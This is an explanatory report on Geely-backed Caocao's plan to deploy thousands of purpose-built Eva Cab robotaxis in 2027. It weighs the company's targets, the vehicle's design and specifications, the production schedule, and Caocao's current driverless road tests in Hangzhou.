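# Caocao's plan to deploy thousands of Eva Cab robotaxis in 2027

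## What did Caocao promise, and who is making the promise?

Caocao (also spelled CaoCao or Cao Cao) is a Chinese ride-hailing company that the carmaker Geely incubated in 2015. Human drivers handle nearly all of its trips. Since early 2025 it has also been testing robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that carry paying passengers, with or without a person aboard who can take over. In April 2026 its chief executive, Gong Xin, said that Caocao would put thousands of a new model, the Eva Cab, on the road in 2027 and have 100,000 by 2030. By the end of June 2026, it had deployed 140 robotaxis, all of an earlier type.

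### The announcement of 24 April 2026

Gong gave the figures in an interview during the Beijing auto show, where the Eva Cab debuted. Reuters reported several commitments in *Geely's Caocao to deploy thousands of fully customised robotaxis in 2027*, and some are much firmer than others.

The first promise is to deploy "thousands" of robotaxis worldwide in 2027. In its press note on the interview, which Tullahoma News carried as *Reuters interviews CaoCao CEO Gong Xin*, Caocao gives the number as "several thousand vehicles" and calls it a target. Both wordings are vague enough that either 2,000 or 9,000 cars would arguably meet the target.

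Gong listed Abu Dhabi, Hong Kong and five mainland Chinese cities as deployment locations, but did not name the five or say how many cars each place would get. On 4 December 2026, Securities Times reported in *曹操出行将在杭州、苏州推进第二代Robotaxi* that Caocao plans to put its third-generation robotaxi (its other name for the Eva Cab) into Hangzhou and Suzhou first. Those are presumably two of the five. It is unclear whether "first" also means before Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong.

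Gong also said that production, delivery and deployment would be almost simultaneous. Taken literally, that means finished cars would not have a long period of testing in a new city before carrying the public. The number of cars deployed in 2027 would also depend heavily on the month the factory starts. Earlier in April, Gong had given a more exact date for mass production, the first half of 2027, as Cao reported in *Hong Kong-listed CaoCao hails heavy-asset strategy as China's robotaxi race gathers pace*. The April press note and the October 2026 announcements give only the year.

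Gong's schedule has large-scale delivery beginning in 2028, so most of the growth would come after the thousands of cabs planned for 2027. Reuters described a fleet that expands to 100,000 by 2030, while the press note gives 100,000 as "cumulative deployment". A cumulative count includes cars that Caocao has since scrapped or withdrawn, so the fleet in service could be smaller. "By 2030" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year. If 3,000 Eva Cabs are on the road when 2027 ends, Caocao needs another 97,000, which is about 32,000 a year if the deadline is the end of 2030 and about 48,500 a year if it is the beginning.

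Gong also forecast that only three or four robotaxi firms will survive in China by 2030, and that Caocao, with Geely behind it, will be one of them. Caocao can't be held to a prediction about its rivals, but the forecast helps to explain its hurry, because if Gong is right, a firm still running pilot fleets in 2029 will be too late. GMT8 Press, in *Cao Cao is betting on self-driving taxis and artificial intelligence* (2026), reported on 13 April that he expects Caocao eventually to take more than 15 per cent of the autonomous driving market, well under the 25 per cent that each firm would have if four survivors split it evenly.

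### Robotaxis, Level 4 and purpose-built cars

A driverless taxi needs Level 4 automation on the engineering body SAE International's scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which many new private cars offer, the system steers and brakes, but a driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set areas and conditions. If something fails, it must reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over. Engineers call this a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

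The set areas and conditions can be narrow. On 27 July 2026, Caocao began road tests in Hangzhou's Binjiang District with no safety operator in the car. The cars accepted only ride requests triggered by designated stations, according to *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads* (Monika, 2026).

A safety operator is a person in the car who can take over the driving. A robotaxi that carries one saves little or nothing on labour, because it still needs an employee for every hour it works. Cao noted that most robotaxis in China still needed a safety operator in spring 2026. Regulators issue separate permissions for different stages of deployment. For example, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026) describes one type of permit for road tests, another for taxi service with a safety officer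 on board and a third for fully commercial service. Companies use the word "robotaxi" for cars at any of these stages.

Even without a safety operator in the car, staff in a control centre provide remote assistance. They advise the car or step in when it is stuck, but do not drive it continuously. Gong regards this as an advantage of fleets over private cars. In KrASIA's *CaoCao Mobility's RoboX plan targets autonomous driving's next phase*, he says a remote operator can intervene in a "corner case", a rare situation that the software has not learned to handle, whereas no private owner would accept a stranger in the cloud watching the car every day.

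Most robotaxis now on public roads are mass-market cars with sensors and computers added. A purpose-built robotaxi, such as Caocao's Eva Cab, is designed from the start for driverless passenger service. Gasgoo's *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Engineering Prototype Rolls Off the Line* (2026) cites unnamed industry experts who say this improves sensor placement, cabin space and running costs. In its filings, Caocao has for years also used "purpose-built" for ordinary cars with a steering wheel and a human driver that Geely adapted to ride-hailing. Its "second-generation purpose-built vehicle", the Caocao 60, is one of these. Its second-generation robotaxi, the model it runs now, is a different vehicle that comes from the factory with automated-driving parts installed.

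### Caocao and Geely

Caocao is a large, established conventional ride-hailing business. Reuters ranks its platform second in China, after Didi. It listed in Hong Kong in June 2025. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports service in 215 cities, a monthly average of 758,000 active drivers and 44.6 million monthly active users.

Caocao's figure of 44.6 million users is probably too high. Many of them reach Caocao through aggregation platforms, apps that pass one ride request to several companies. Caocao states in a note that it cannot remove duplicates between those platforms, so someone who books through two of them counts twice. Caocao paid the platforms 829 million yuan in commissions in the first half of 2026, about 8 per cent of its revenue. This reliance on other firms' apps matters for robotaxis because it gives Caocao less control over its relationship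 with customers than the user figure would suggest.

Caocao has lost money in every full year for which it has published results, though the losses have shrunk. In 2025 it lost 614 million yuan on revenue of 20.2 billion, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and it made its first adjusted quarterly profit at the end of that year. It lost another 380 million yuan in the first half of 2026.

Li Shufu, the founder and chairman of Geely Holding, is also Caocao's controlling shareholder. At a conference in Haikou in August 2025, he called Caocao the group's key platform for bringing robotaxis to market, according to Caocao's investor pages. Gasgoo reports that Geely is responsible for engineering and producing the Eva Cab, while Caocao contributes its experience running fleets and helps define the product.

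Gong's promise of thousands of Eva Cabs in 2027 therefore depends on a factory that he does not run. On 21 April, three days before the interview, Geely Automobile Group also announced that it would show the prototype in Beijing and that a version customised for Caocao would go into mass production in 2027, according to Caocao's *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Prototype to Be Unveiled* (2026).

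The common owner makes this dependence less risky than it would be between unrelated companies, and Geely has its own reasons to deliver. Monika reports in *Beyond cars* that the group aims to sell more than 6.5 million vehicles a year worldwide by 2030. All 100,000 robotaxis would be about 1.5 per cent of one year's sales at that level. Factory capacity is therefore unlikely to stop the plan, although a new model could still be late for other reasons.

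### From 100 cities to 200,000 vehicles

Gong has kept roughly the same timeline for two years. In a November 2024 talk carried by Moomoo, he forecast that robotaxis in China would begin developing rapidly in 2027 and reach maturity at scale in 2030. That forecast was for the industry and did not yet include a number of cars. Caocao started its first pilots in Suzhou and Hangzhou in February 2025.

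Caocao announced its first big target on 10 December 2025, under the slogan "100 Cities, 100 Billion in 10 Years". It aimed to expand its robotaxis to 100 cities and reach revenue of 100 billion yuan within a decade, about five times its 2025 revenue. A Caocao statement of 11 February 2026 lays out the plan in three steps. The first was to validate the technology in small pilots. In the second, now under way, Caocao means to remove the safety operators and try mixed fleets, in which human-driven and driverless cars serve the same customers. In the third, it plans to introduce purpose-built robotaxis and offer commercial service around the world. The order matters for judging the 2027 promise, because the Eva Cab is supposed to arrive after Caocao has learned to run its current cars with nobody at the wheel.

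On 22 January 2026, six weeks after the slogan, Caocao announced at Geely Holding's annual strategy briefing that it would deploy 100,000 purpose-built robotaxis by 2030, according to ACN Newswire's *CaoCao Inc. Ushers in China's Fully Purpose-Built Robotaxi Era* (2026). This shortened the timeframe from ten years to about five. The February statement added the word "cumulatively".

In interviews in April, Gong gave targets for 2026 and 2027. He told reporters to expect five or six Chinese cities with about 100 cars in each in 2026, according to GMT8 Press, which would make 500 or 600 cars. By late October, expansion to new cities was ahead of fleet growth. Chen (2026), in *曹操出行龚昕：构建以AI大模型、车路协同、智能座舱为核心的智慧出行创新生态*, counted six cities and a fleet of more than 200 cars. For 2027, Gong gave Reuters the target of thousands of cars and the list of places. The 2030 goal had not changed since January,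 but on 24 April he added an intermediate target soon enough for outsiders to check.

At a motor show in Hong Kong on 18 June, Caocao presented RoboX, a Geely programme for driverless vehicles in which Caocao is the main commercial operator. Caocao's announcement of RoboX (2026) includes a "Dual 100,000 Plan" for 100,000 robotaxis and 100,000 driverless delivery vans by 2030. Geely's commercial-vehicle brand, Farizon, is the partner for the vans. The programme also includes driverless buses and trucks, in unspecified numbers. The planned total had doubled within five months to 200,000 vehicles, while the robotaxi fleet stood at 140.

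The vans are already a business, though a new one. Caocao put its first batch into commercial service in Changsha on 15 July. It offers them for sale, for lease or as a delivery service (Monika, 2026, *CaoCao launches Robovan commercial operations in Changsha*). They may reach volume sooner than the taxis because they have no passengers to protect, but they will also compete with the taxis for managers and engineers.

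### What Caocao put in its filings

Caocao's shareholder documents are much vaguer than its statements to the press. Its 2025 annual report, published in spring 2026, omits the January briefing's figure of 100,000 from the section on robotaxi plans. Caocao wrote there that by 2030 Geely Group "is expected to deploy a certain scale of fully customized Robotaxi vehicles", and it did not name itself as the company deploying them. The report does give dates for the car itself, with a debut by the end of 2026 and mass production from 2027.

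In August, two months after the RoboX launch, Caocao omitted even those dates from its interim results. The outlook section gives no fleet target or production year for the Eva Cab, only an intention to "accelerate the development" of it with Geely. Gong had named Abu Dhabi in April as a launch city for 2027, but the company now wrote that it was "prudently assessing" suitable uses and business models there.

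There is an innocent explanation for much of this. Hong Kong's Listing Rules forbid companies to present favourable possibilities as certain, or to give projections without enough qualification, in the documents the rules require. A lawyer who read "100,000 by 2030" in a draft would want either a page of assumptions or a softer phrase, and the company used a softer phrase, "a certain scale". The silence in August was not a retreat either, since both Gasgoo and Chen still reported in October that mass production would happen in 2027. Still, an investor who relied on the filings alone would not know that thousands of cars are due next year.

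The target commits Caocao to some extent. Gong, the chief executive and the board's only executive director, named a year and two cities outside the mainland, so a shortfall at the end of 2027 will be visible and he will be responsible for it. Partners and city governments may also plan around the figure. But none of the announcements includes a firm order for the cars, a price, a budget or a penalty for missing the date, and Caocao can revise the plan whenever it likes.

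Caocao has also never defined "deploy". The interim results use the word for 140 cars that are used for both "testing and operation", so a deployed robotaxi need not be driverless, open to the public, or earning fares. It is also unclear whether Caocao has to own the cars, since it sold more than 15,000 vehicles to fleet partners and drivers in 2025. Two thousand Eva Cabs running short routes in test zones, with safety operators in the front seats, would satisfy the April 2026 wording.

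## What is the Eva Cab, and is it ready to build?

The Eva Cab is an electric people carrier that seats four passengers and, according to Caocao, has no place for a driver. Geely is not yet ready to build it in volume. In October 2026, Geely and Caocao completed the first engineering prototype, which lets engineers test a production-ready design before mass production. A start in 2027 is achievable, but having thousands of cars on the road by the end of that year would require almost every remaining step to go right.

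### The cabin, the doors and the battery

Visitors to the Beijing auto show in April could not get inside the car, according to AutoBuzz's *Geely's Eva Cab is China's first purpose-built level 4 autonomous taxi* (2026). Most descriptions of the interior therefore come from the companies, and they differ in detail. Caocao says in a release carried by KBEW 98 Country (2026) that the car has no steering wheel or front passenger seat. Geely left out both points in its own release, *Geely Technology Ecosystem on Full Display* (2026), and did not mention pedals. Ubergizmo (2026) reports that the cabin has no pedals, and Zhao Chenhui, technology chief of Caocao's RoboX unit, told Wallstreetcn in September that the car drops conventional driving controls.

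Carscoops (2026), however, reported that the show car's front seats apparently fold away when not needed, which is hard to reconcile with Caocao's description. The lack of a steering wheel is well documented, but the production car's exact seating remains unclear.

The Eva Cab has no driver's position, so Geely can use the front of the cabin for passengers, who sit face to face. It seats four, as many as an ordinary taxi carries, so the layout adds legroom but not capacity. Some passengers have to ride backwards, which makes some people carsick.

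The powered doors slide apart to leave a wide opening, and they can't swing into a passing cyclist. Zhao said they are partly meant to save time in the last few metres of a pick-up or drop-off. He pointed out that without a driver, the car and its support staff have to recognise a safe place to stop, help the passenger find the right vehicle and deal with a door that has not closed.

Smaller design choices follow from the same change. Reuters reported that the cabin has no enclosed door pockets, so passengers are less likely to leave things behind. A robotaxi has no driver who might notice a forgotten phone before the next passenger gets in. Geely also chose a less powerful motor than many private electric cars have, because taxi passengers don't pay for fast acceleration and a smaller motor is cheaper.

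Gong told Reuters that the car would cost less partly because it lacks a luxury interior. The show car had a glass roof, solid wood trim and armrests that Geely calls "Orchid Pavilion and Meandering Streams". The version for Caocao will presumably be plainer, so the public has probably not seen its cabin yet.

The Eva Cab also supports automated battery swapping, in which a station replaces the empty battery with a charged one. An Conghui, a senior executive at Geely Holding, said in September that the robotaxi under development would use swapping (IT Home, 2026). Geely has 448 stations that can swap a battery in 60 seconds, according to *Geely reveals China's first in-house L4 robotaxi prototype at Auto China 2026* (Ian, 2026). That suits a taxi, which loses fares whenever it stands still, and nobody has to plug in a cable. Caocao opened an automated hub with swapping in Hangzhou in December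 2025 (CaoCao, 2025), but Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong would need new stations unless the cars there can also charge by cable.

### What 2,160 lines and 3,000 TOPS measure

Geely's most prominent technical claim is about the lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Geely says it has 2,160 lines (rows of measurements in each scan), measures 25.92 million points a second and has a range of up to 600 metres. More lines let the lidar pick out a small object from further away, because more of the pulses land on it.

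Geely does not name the lidar's maker. A likely candidate is the Chinese company RoboSense, which names Geely as a customer for its EM4 lidar. RoboSense's current product page lists up to 2,160 lines and a range of up to 600 metres for the EM4, but 41.04 million points a second. The figure of 25.92 million appears on an older RoboSense page, for a version with 1,080 lines.

The older figure of 25.92 million points a second matches the EM4's specifications. The EM4 covers 120 degrees horizontally and 27 degrees vertically, and EVMagz gives its resolution as 0.05 by 0.025 degrees. That makes 2,400 points in each of 1,080 rows, or 2.592 million points per scan, and ten scans a second give exactly 25.92 million. If Geely's lidar has twice as many rows but the same number of points a second, it collects no more data than the EM4 and must either measure half as many points in each row or scan half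 as often. It may do so, or somebody at Geely may have combined figures from two data sheets.

The range is also a best case. EVMagz puts the EM4's range at 300 metres for dark surfaces and 250 metres for a black cardboard box measuring 40 by 25 centimetres. Even 250 metres is ample in a city, where a car going 50 kilometres an hour can stop within about 30 metres. The harder cases are pedestrians hidden from any lidar by a parked van, and those the lidar detects but whose next move the software predicts wrongly.

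Geely also claims more than 3,000 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) of computing power from three chips, two by Nvidia and one by Qualcomm. This is a theoretical maximum that depends on how precise the chip maker assumes each calculation must be, and it leaves out how much of the capacity the software can use. The Qualcomm chip, the Snapdragon 8397, is also made for screens and voice assistants, so part of the total probably has little to do with driving.

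It is also unclear whether the specification has settled. Two days before the debut, Ian described a prototype with two Nvidia chips, 1,400 TOPS, five lidars and more than 31 sensing components in all. Logipedia's *Geely Introduces China's New Robotaxi EVA Cab* lists 43. The lidar technology was also new in April. Only three days before the show, RoboSense launched what it called the first automotive-grade chip with a native 2,160 lines, Gasgoo reported in *RoboSense launches EOCENE architecture and Two Flagship Chips* (2026).

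More sensors and faster chips give the software more to work with, but they don't show how well it drives. To show that, Geely would have to publish crashes and interventions per kilometre for driverless cars on comparable roads. According to Logipedia, the company reports a 95 per cent success rate in complex manoeuvres, but the figure means little without a definition of success. The other 5 per cent could be dangerous errors, which would make the car unfit for the road, or moments of excessive caution, in which case it might be very good.

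Rival cars have similar hardware. According to Ian, the GXR, a robotaxi from the Chinese driving-software company WeRide, has 2,000 TOPS and a lidar with the same maximum range of 600 metres.

### Steering and braking without a driver

The Eva Cab's backup systems matter more to safety than its chips do. If the power steering or brake assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel by force or press the pedal harder. Passengers in an Eva Cab can't do either, and remote staff, who don't drive the car continuously, can't do it for them. The car has to carry out its own minimal-risk manoeuvre with whatever still works.

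Caocao therefore lists redundancy in steering, braking, power supply and computing, meaning that a second component can take over if the first fails. The computer controls the steering and brakes "by wire", using electronic signals instead of a steering column or pedal. This makes the power supply critical, because a backup steering motor is useless if it loses power along with the first. Each motor therefore needs a separate source. The car also cleans its own sensors, since mud can disable a lidar as effectively as a broken part can.

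A backup helps most when it fails for different reasons from the main system. Suppose, for illustration, that a braking system fails once in 100,000 hours of driving. If a second system fails equally often and for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 per cent of failures hit both systems, because of a shared software fault or water in a shared connector, the car will lose its brakes completely about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day drives 365 million hours a year, so it would have about 36 complete brake failures a year instead of about one every 27 years.

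Caocao's list of backup systems is therefore only a start. Engineers still have to show that a single fault can't disable both a system and its backup. They test this on real vehicles by cutting power, breaking connections and feeding in false signals. Caocao's April release contains no failure rates or test results, and it could hardly have included any six months before the first engineering prototype.

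According to Caocao, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis said at a Caocao event that trust in robotaxis depends on building safety in from the outset, coordinating the cars with the cloud and dispatch systems, and monitoring them throughout operation. He also said that Caocao's approach closely matched these principles, but he was speaking as a guest, and his remark does not replace an inspection of the car.

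### Purpose-built or converted?

Caocao argues, with some justification, that a purpose-built car avoids hidden faults that come from retrofitting. Engineers who add lidars to a finished car have to work around its roof, wiring and airflow. In a new design, they can give each sensor a clear view, a washer and two power supplies. They can also choose seats and door mechanisms that survive constant use, and surfaces that a machine can clean. Zhao said the team had removed features that a fleet vehicle doesn't need and designed the heavily used parts to last longer.

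But the argument works best against crude conversions, in which a workshop bolts equipment onto a showroom car. Many converted robotaxis are better than that, including Caocao's own second-generation model, which is equipped at the factory. Pony.ai, one of the leading Chinese robotaxi companies, designed its seventh-generation system to last ten years or 600,000 kilometres and put it into models from Toyota, BAIC and GAC, according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). Caocao promises that the Eva Cab will last two to three times as long as an ordinary passenger car but gives no figure in kilometres, so nobody can say which of the two would last longer. Pony.ai's figure also covers the driving system and not necessarily the seats and hinges.

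Conversion is also faster. Pony.ai showed its three models in April 2025 and scheduled production for later that year, because its partners already knew how to build the cars.

A purpose-built car also carries more commercial risk. If demand disappoints, Caocao could remove the equipment from a converted car and sell the car to a private buyer, or assign it to one of its own drivers the next day. An Eva Cab without controls is useful only to another robotaxi operator. If the driving software is late, or a city requires a safety operator behind a steering wheel, the car can't operate at all. Approval is also harder, because vehicle rules generally assume that someone will steer and brake.

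The missing controls also complicate testing. Zhao said that Caocao is using 2026 to test automated driving, passenger interaction and mixed dispatch on its current cars, and will apply the results to the Eva Cab. Much of that should transfer, but sensors in new positions produce different data, and a new body steers and brakes differently, so engineers will have to test the driving again in the new car. They would need to add temporary controls to do this with a safety operator aboard, and Caocao has not described any.

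Geely already builds a compromise between the two approaches, the GXR, which WeRide developed with Geely's Farizon brand. It has no front passenger seat, which leaves more legroom in the second and third rows, according to IHS Markit, but it keeps a steering wheel. RoboSense (2026) expected production of a new version to start in the third quarter of 2026, with 2,000 planned. Geely therefore has recent experience building robotaxis, though for one of Caocao's rivals.

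A purpose-built car makes sense for a fleet of 100,000, because the design cost is spread over many cars and small savings on each one add up. But it is the riskier choice for the first few thousand in 2027. A converted car would give Caocao a way to keep operating if something went wrong.

### Is it China's first?

Geely and Caocao both call the Eva Cab "China's first purpose-built Robotaxi". InsideEVs disputes this in *Geely Says This Is China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi. I'm Not So Sure*, and says the first was the Apollo RT6, which the Chinese internet company Baidu launched in 2022. InsideEVs is right on the usual meaning of "purpose-built", because Baidu designed the RT6 for its robotaxi service. The RT6 looks like a fairly conventional people carrier and has a steering wheel, but Baidu designed it so that it could leave out the wheel when regulators allowed.

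Geely itself had worked on a robotaxi even earlier. In December 2021 Waymo, the American robotaxi company, described a vehicle that Geely's Zeekr brand was designing for it, with a flat floor, a low step and no pillar between the front and rear doors. Waymo wrote that its passengers would "one day" ride in an interior without a steering wheel and pedals. This shows that the basic idea of the Eva Cab had been around at Geely for more than four years, though it doesn't settle who was first in China, because that car was for American roads.

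The Eva Cab might still meet a narrower claim, as the first robotaxi without any driver's controls that a Chinese carmaker mass-produces for service in China. Companies in this business often claim such qualified firsts. In May 2026, for example, the carmaker Xpeng announced the first robotaxi that a mainland Chinese carmaker had mass-produced using only technology developed in-house, according to S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*.

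The most similar vehicle outside China is the robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary. Like the Eva Cab, it has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals, as *Robotaxi Reimagined* describes. The Zoox vehicle drives equally well in either direction, so it rarely needs to turn round in a narrow street, and it runs for 16 hours on one charge. The Eva Cab has a distinct front and back and relies on quick battery swaps to work long days.

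Tesla's Cybercab, first shown in October 2024, also has no steering wheel or pedals, but it seats only two. Most taxi trips carry one or two people, so a smaller, cheaper car can serve most of the demand. The Eva Cab can also carry a family, but it would drive around with empty seats for much of the day. Neither approach is obviously better, and a large operator might want both.

### From the show stand to the production line

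The Eva Cab of April 2026 was a show car. Parrott (2026) wrote in *Move over Tesla Cybercab* that it was already in "various prototype tests", but those can't have involved an engineering prototype, because Caocao announced the first one on 20 October. That prototype is part of project EO5M and marks the start of real-vehicle validation, according to *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Engineering Prototype Rolls Off the Production Line* (Sia, 2026). Carmakers also use "rolls off the production line" for single prototypes, so the title doesn't necessarily mean that manufacturing has started.

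Such a vehicle normally goes through several more steps before volume production. Engineers build more prototypes, crash some of them, and run others for months on rough tracks and in extreme heat and cold, changing the parts that fail. Meanwhile, suppliers make the moulds and presses for the final parts, so late design changes are expensive. The factory then uses those parts to build trial cars on the real line, to check that ordinary workers can build the car consistently. The government also has to approve the model for sale or use. Production starts only after that, usually slowly. Established carmakers have commonly taken eighteen months to two years from the first engineering prototypes to the start of production, while the faster Chinese companies need about a year.

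Caocao has less time than that if it keeps to its most precise date, the first half of 2027, which Ian also reported. The period from the October announcement to the end of June is just over eight months, and includes a winter for cold-weather tests but no Chinese summer. Geely could test in a climate chamber or somewhere that gets hot earlier in the year, and it may have tested many components before October. But heat matters for a car that is supposed to start work in Abu Dhabi. The end of 2027, fourteen months after the announcement, is a much more reasonable deadline for starting production.

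The robotaxi that the American carmaker Lucid, the software company Nuro and Uber are developing from Lucid's existing Gravity SUV gives some idea of the pace. The first engineering vehicle arrived on 25 September 2025, according to RoboSense's *Digital LiDAR Becomes the Go-To Choice* (2025), and in April 2026 Carscoops still expected the robotaxi "later this year". A launch at the end of 2026 would come fifteen months after the first engineering vehicle. At the same pace, the Eva Cab would launch in January 2028, and Lucid did not have to develop a new body.

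Xpeng also used an existing platform. Electrek (2026) reported that the company obtained a permit for road tests in January 2026 and planned pilot rides for the second half of the year, with no safety officer in the car by early 2027. Electrek called this schedule aggressive, but it still leaves months between the first mass-produced car and driverless service, while Gong's plan for the Eva Cab leaves almost no gap.

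Zoox is the only one of these companies to have taken a car without manual controls from debut to public rides, and it was much slower, unveiling the vehicle in December 2020 and opening a service in Las Vegas in September 2025. Software and regulation caused much of the delay, so Geely won't necessarily need five years to build a car, but a finished vehicle may still wait a long time for permission and for software good enough to drive it.

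Some coverage puts the Eva Cab's start later than Caocao does. Parrott wrote that service would begin in 2028 in a handful of Chinese cities, possibly confusing this with Gong's date for large-scale delivery, which is also 2028. Ubergizmo reported that industry analysts were cautious about 2027 because of Geely's difficulties with other projects in China, but this is weak evidence because it identified neither the analysts nor the projects.

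Caocao named no factory, production month or price in its October announcement. Gong had declined to give Reuters a price in April, saying only that the car would cost less than a private one. According to Caocao's own account of the interview, which Tullahoma News carried, the cost will "eventually" fall below that of private cars as operations grow, so the first Eva Cabs may well cost more than private cars.

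Competitors have been more specific about cost. Pony.ai aims to bring the full cost of a robotaxi, including the battery and driving equipment, below 230,000 yuan in 2027, according to S&P Global's *Auto China 2026* (2026). Sacra's *China's Robotaxi Cost Advantage* puts Baidu's RT6 at around $28,000.

The lack of a production month matters most for the promise of "thousands" in 2027. To finish 3,000 cars by the end of December, Geely would have to average 500 a month if it started in July, or 1,000 a month if it started in October. Either rate is small for Geely, but in the first months of building a new model, a factory finds faults that the prototypes did not reveal. Those faults are harder than usual to fix after delivery if the car has no steering wheel.

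## How far has Caocao got with driverless rides?

Caocao does not yet run a driverless taxi service. By early December 2026 it had more than 250 second-generation robotaxis in China, and since July it has been testing in one district of Hangzhou with nobody in the driver's seat. It has not announced any paid rides without a safety operator. It has published too little about how the cars drive for outsiders to tell whether they are safer than human drivers.

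### From the first pilots to 250 cars

Caocao began researching robotaxis in 2020 and started its first pilots on 28 February 2025, in Suzhou and Hangzhou. Its launch announcement (2025) describes the cars as modified versions of the Lynk & Co Z10, an electric saloon from one of Geely's brands. Caocao only began preparing for business abroad in November 2025, according to its annual report, although EVMagz's *Lotus Robotics, CaoCao Mobility Unveil Autonomous Ride-Hailing Platform in China* mentions a plan to go global by the end of that year.

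The cars drove little at first. Lau (2025) reported that they had covered just over 15,000 kilometres in automated-driving tests in the two cities by the end of June 2025. A single taxi driving 200 kilometres a day would cover that distance in about two and a half months.

The second-generation robotaxi followed in December 2025, and the fleet grew quickly over the winter. Most of the counts below come from Caocao's announcements and filings, but the last two come from the news site Huanqiu's *曹操出行物理AI全场景智能通行样板项目落地苏州* (2026) and from Securities Times.

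| Date | Robotaxis | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2026 | 100 | Fleet in Hangzhou's Binjiang District |
| Spring 2026 | 90 | Second-generation cars in all cities |
| 30 June 2026 | 140 | Second-generation cars in all cities |
| 27 July 2026 | about 100 | Fleet in Hangzhou |
| 27 October 2026 | over 200 | Second-generation cars in six cities |
| 4 December 2026 | over 250 | Second-generation cars in seven cities and areas |

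The first two rows seem to conflict. The annual report's count of 90 covers every city and is later than the 100 announced in February, since the report mentions an acquisition that closed on 24 March. Most likely, at least ten of the cars in Binjiang were older ones from the first pilots. The February announcement, Media OutReach Newswire's *CaoCao Robotaxi Fleet Reaches 100 Vehicles* (2026), calls the fleet a milestone in the "Robotaxi 2.0 phase" but does not say that all 100 cars were second-generation models. Alternatively, the annual report may contain an outdated sentence. Caocao has not explained the difference.

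The Hangzhou fleet hardly changed between February and July, so the growth in spring came mostly from other cities or from replacing older cars. Since the end of June, Caocao has added about 22 cars a month. At that rate, it will end 2026 with roughly half the 500 or 600 cars Gong told reporters to expect.

The fleet is also thinly spread. Its locations include Hangzhou, Suzhou, Zhuhai, Xi'an and the tourist town of Wuzhen. If Hangzhou still has about 100 cars, the other six places have about 25 each on average. That is enough to learn the local roads, but probably not enough to keep waits short across a city.

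### The test in Binjiang

On 1 April 2026, Caocao announced in its statement on the permit (2026) that it had become the first company in Hangzhou allowed to test robotaxis on public roads without a safety operator aboard. The tests began almost four months later, on 27 July. Caocao gave no reason for the gap.

The test is deliberately easy in some respects. The cars stay within set parts of Binjiang and take requests only from designated stations, so the software doesn't have to find a legal and safe place to stop near wherever a customer is, which is one of the harder parts of a taxi driver's job. Caocao said in a March 2026 announcement that it had activated more than 3,600 virtual pick-up and drop-off points in Binjiang and the centre of neighbouring Xiaoshan district. It has not disclosed how many of them the driverless test uses, or how many cars take part.

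The cars in Caocao's test probably carry no staff, though this is not entirely clear. Caocao's announcement of the test (2026) says there is no safety driver "behind the wheel", but Chinese robotaxi companies have often moved the safety operator to another seat before removing them altogether. Still, the permit allows tests with no safety operator aboard, and the trade outlet 网约车内参 (2026) wrote in *又一家打车平台，进行主驾无安全员测试，加快布局无人驾驶出租车* that only passengers remain in the car.

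Monika called the programme a road test, not a fully open commercial service. This distinction has a legal meaning in Hangzhou, where 杭州市人民政府办公厅's *杭州市智能网联车辆创新应用管理实施办法* (2025) requires companies to complete road tests before moving to trial operation and then formal operation of automated vehicles. During trial operation, a company may carry people or goods to explore a business model if it warns them of the risks. In formal operation, a company that charges the public must publish its fares seven days in advance. Since Caocao is still at the road-test stage, the passengers in Binjiang may be employees or invited testers.

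The minimum distances for moving to the next stage are low. A car needs 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving in the area before trial operation, and the same again before formal operation, without committing a traffic violation or causing an accident. A taxi could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten days, so mileage alone can't explain why Caocao had not announced a move to the next stage more than four months after the test began. The company also needs an outside assessment and the city's approval, which presumably take longer.

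On 3 November, Caocao publicly demonstrated a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Caijing's *曹操出行在乌镇峰会展示主驾无人Robotaxi* (2026). A demonstration on a prepared route is much easier than running a taxi service. Caocao also signed an agreement with the town government to conduct more road tests there.

In the most recent news, Securities Times reported on 4 December that Caocao next plans to keep validating the second-generation car's ability to drive without an operator in Hangzhou and Suzhou, while gradually enlarging the operating area. It wants to concentrate on trips to and from transport hubs, journeys in the main urban area and tourist routes. The hub and tourist routes suit a cautious start because many passengers want the same few trips and the cars can learn those roads well.

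### What happens when a passenger calls or a car gets stuck

Every car in the Binjiang test is connected to RAS, Caocao's remote safety platform, which was operating by mid-March 2026. Caocao has not published a full procedure for its staff, but its announcements and Hangzhou's requirements give enough detail to reconstruct the main steps.

If a passenger feels ill, she can press the SOS button, which calls the control centre over the mobile network. An operator answers and checks the live video and the state of the car. Depending on the problem, the operator can let the trip continue, have the car stop somewhere safe, or call an ambulance. Caocao may also have to send its own staff, since there is no driver to help with luggage, a jammed door or an unconscious passenger.

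The call fails if the car has no mobile signal, so Caocao plans to add a satellite link. In July 2025 it promised robotaxis that were "always online, never disconnected", according to ACN Newswire's *Satellite Direct-to-Device* (2025). *Commercial Space Enters Shared Mobility* (2026), a Caocao release from February, says that the second-generation fleet had the satellite equipment and that the emergency function would follow soon. In July 2026 Caocao was still "exploring" a combined satellite and ground connection, according to its account of an AI conference in Shanghai (2026). The equipment uses a type of satellite service designed for small amounts of data, so it could probably carry a distress message but not the video an operator needs to guide a car.

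If a car gets stuck, for example because a badly parked lorry blocks the road and the software can't find a way past, it first carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre on its own, in case it has lost its connection. It then alerts an operator, unless the platform has already noticed the fault. The operator studies the video and sends an instruction, such as permission to go round the lorry or a different route, and the car's own software does the steering.

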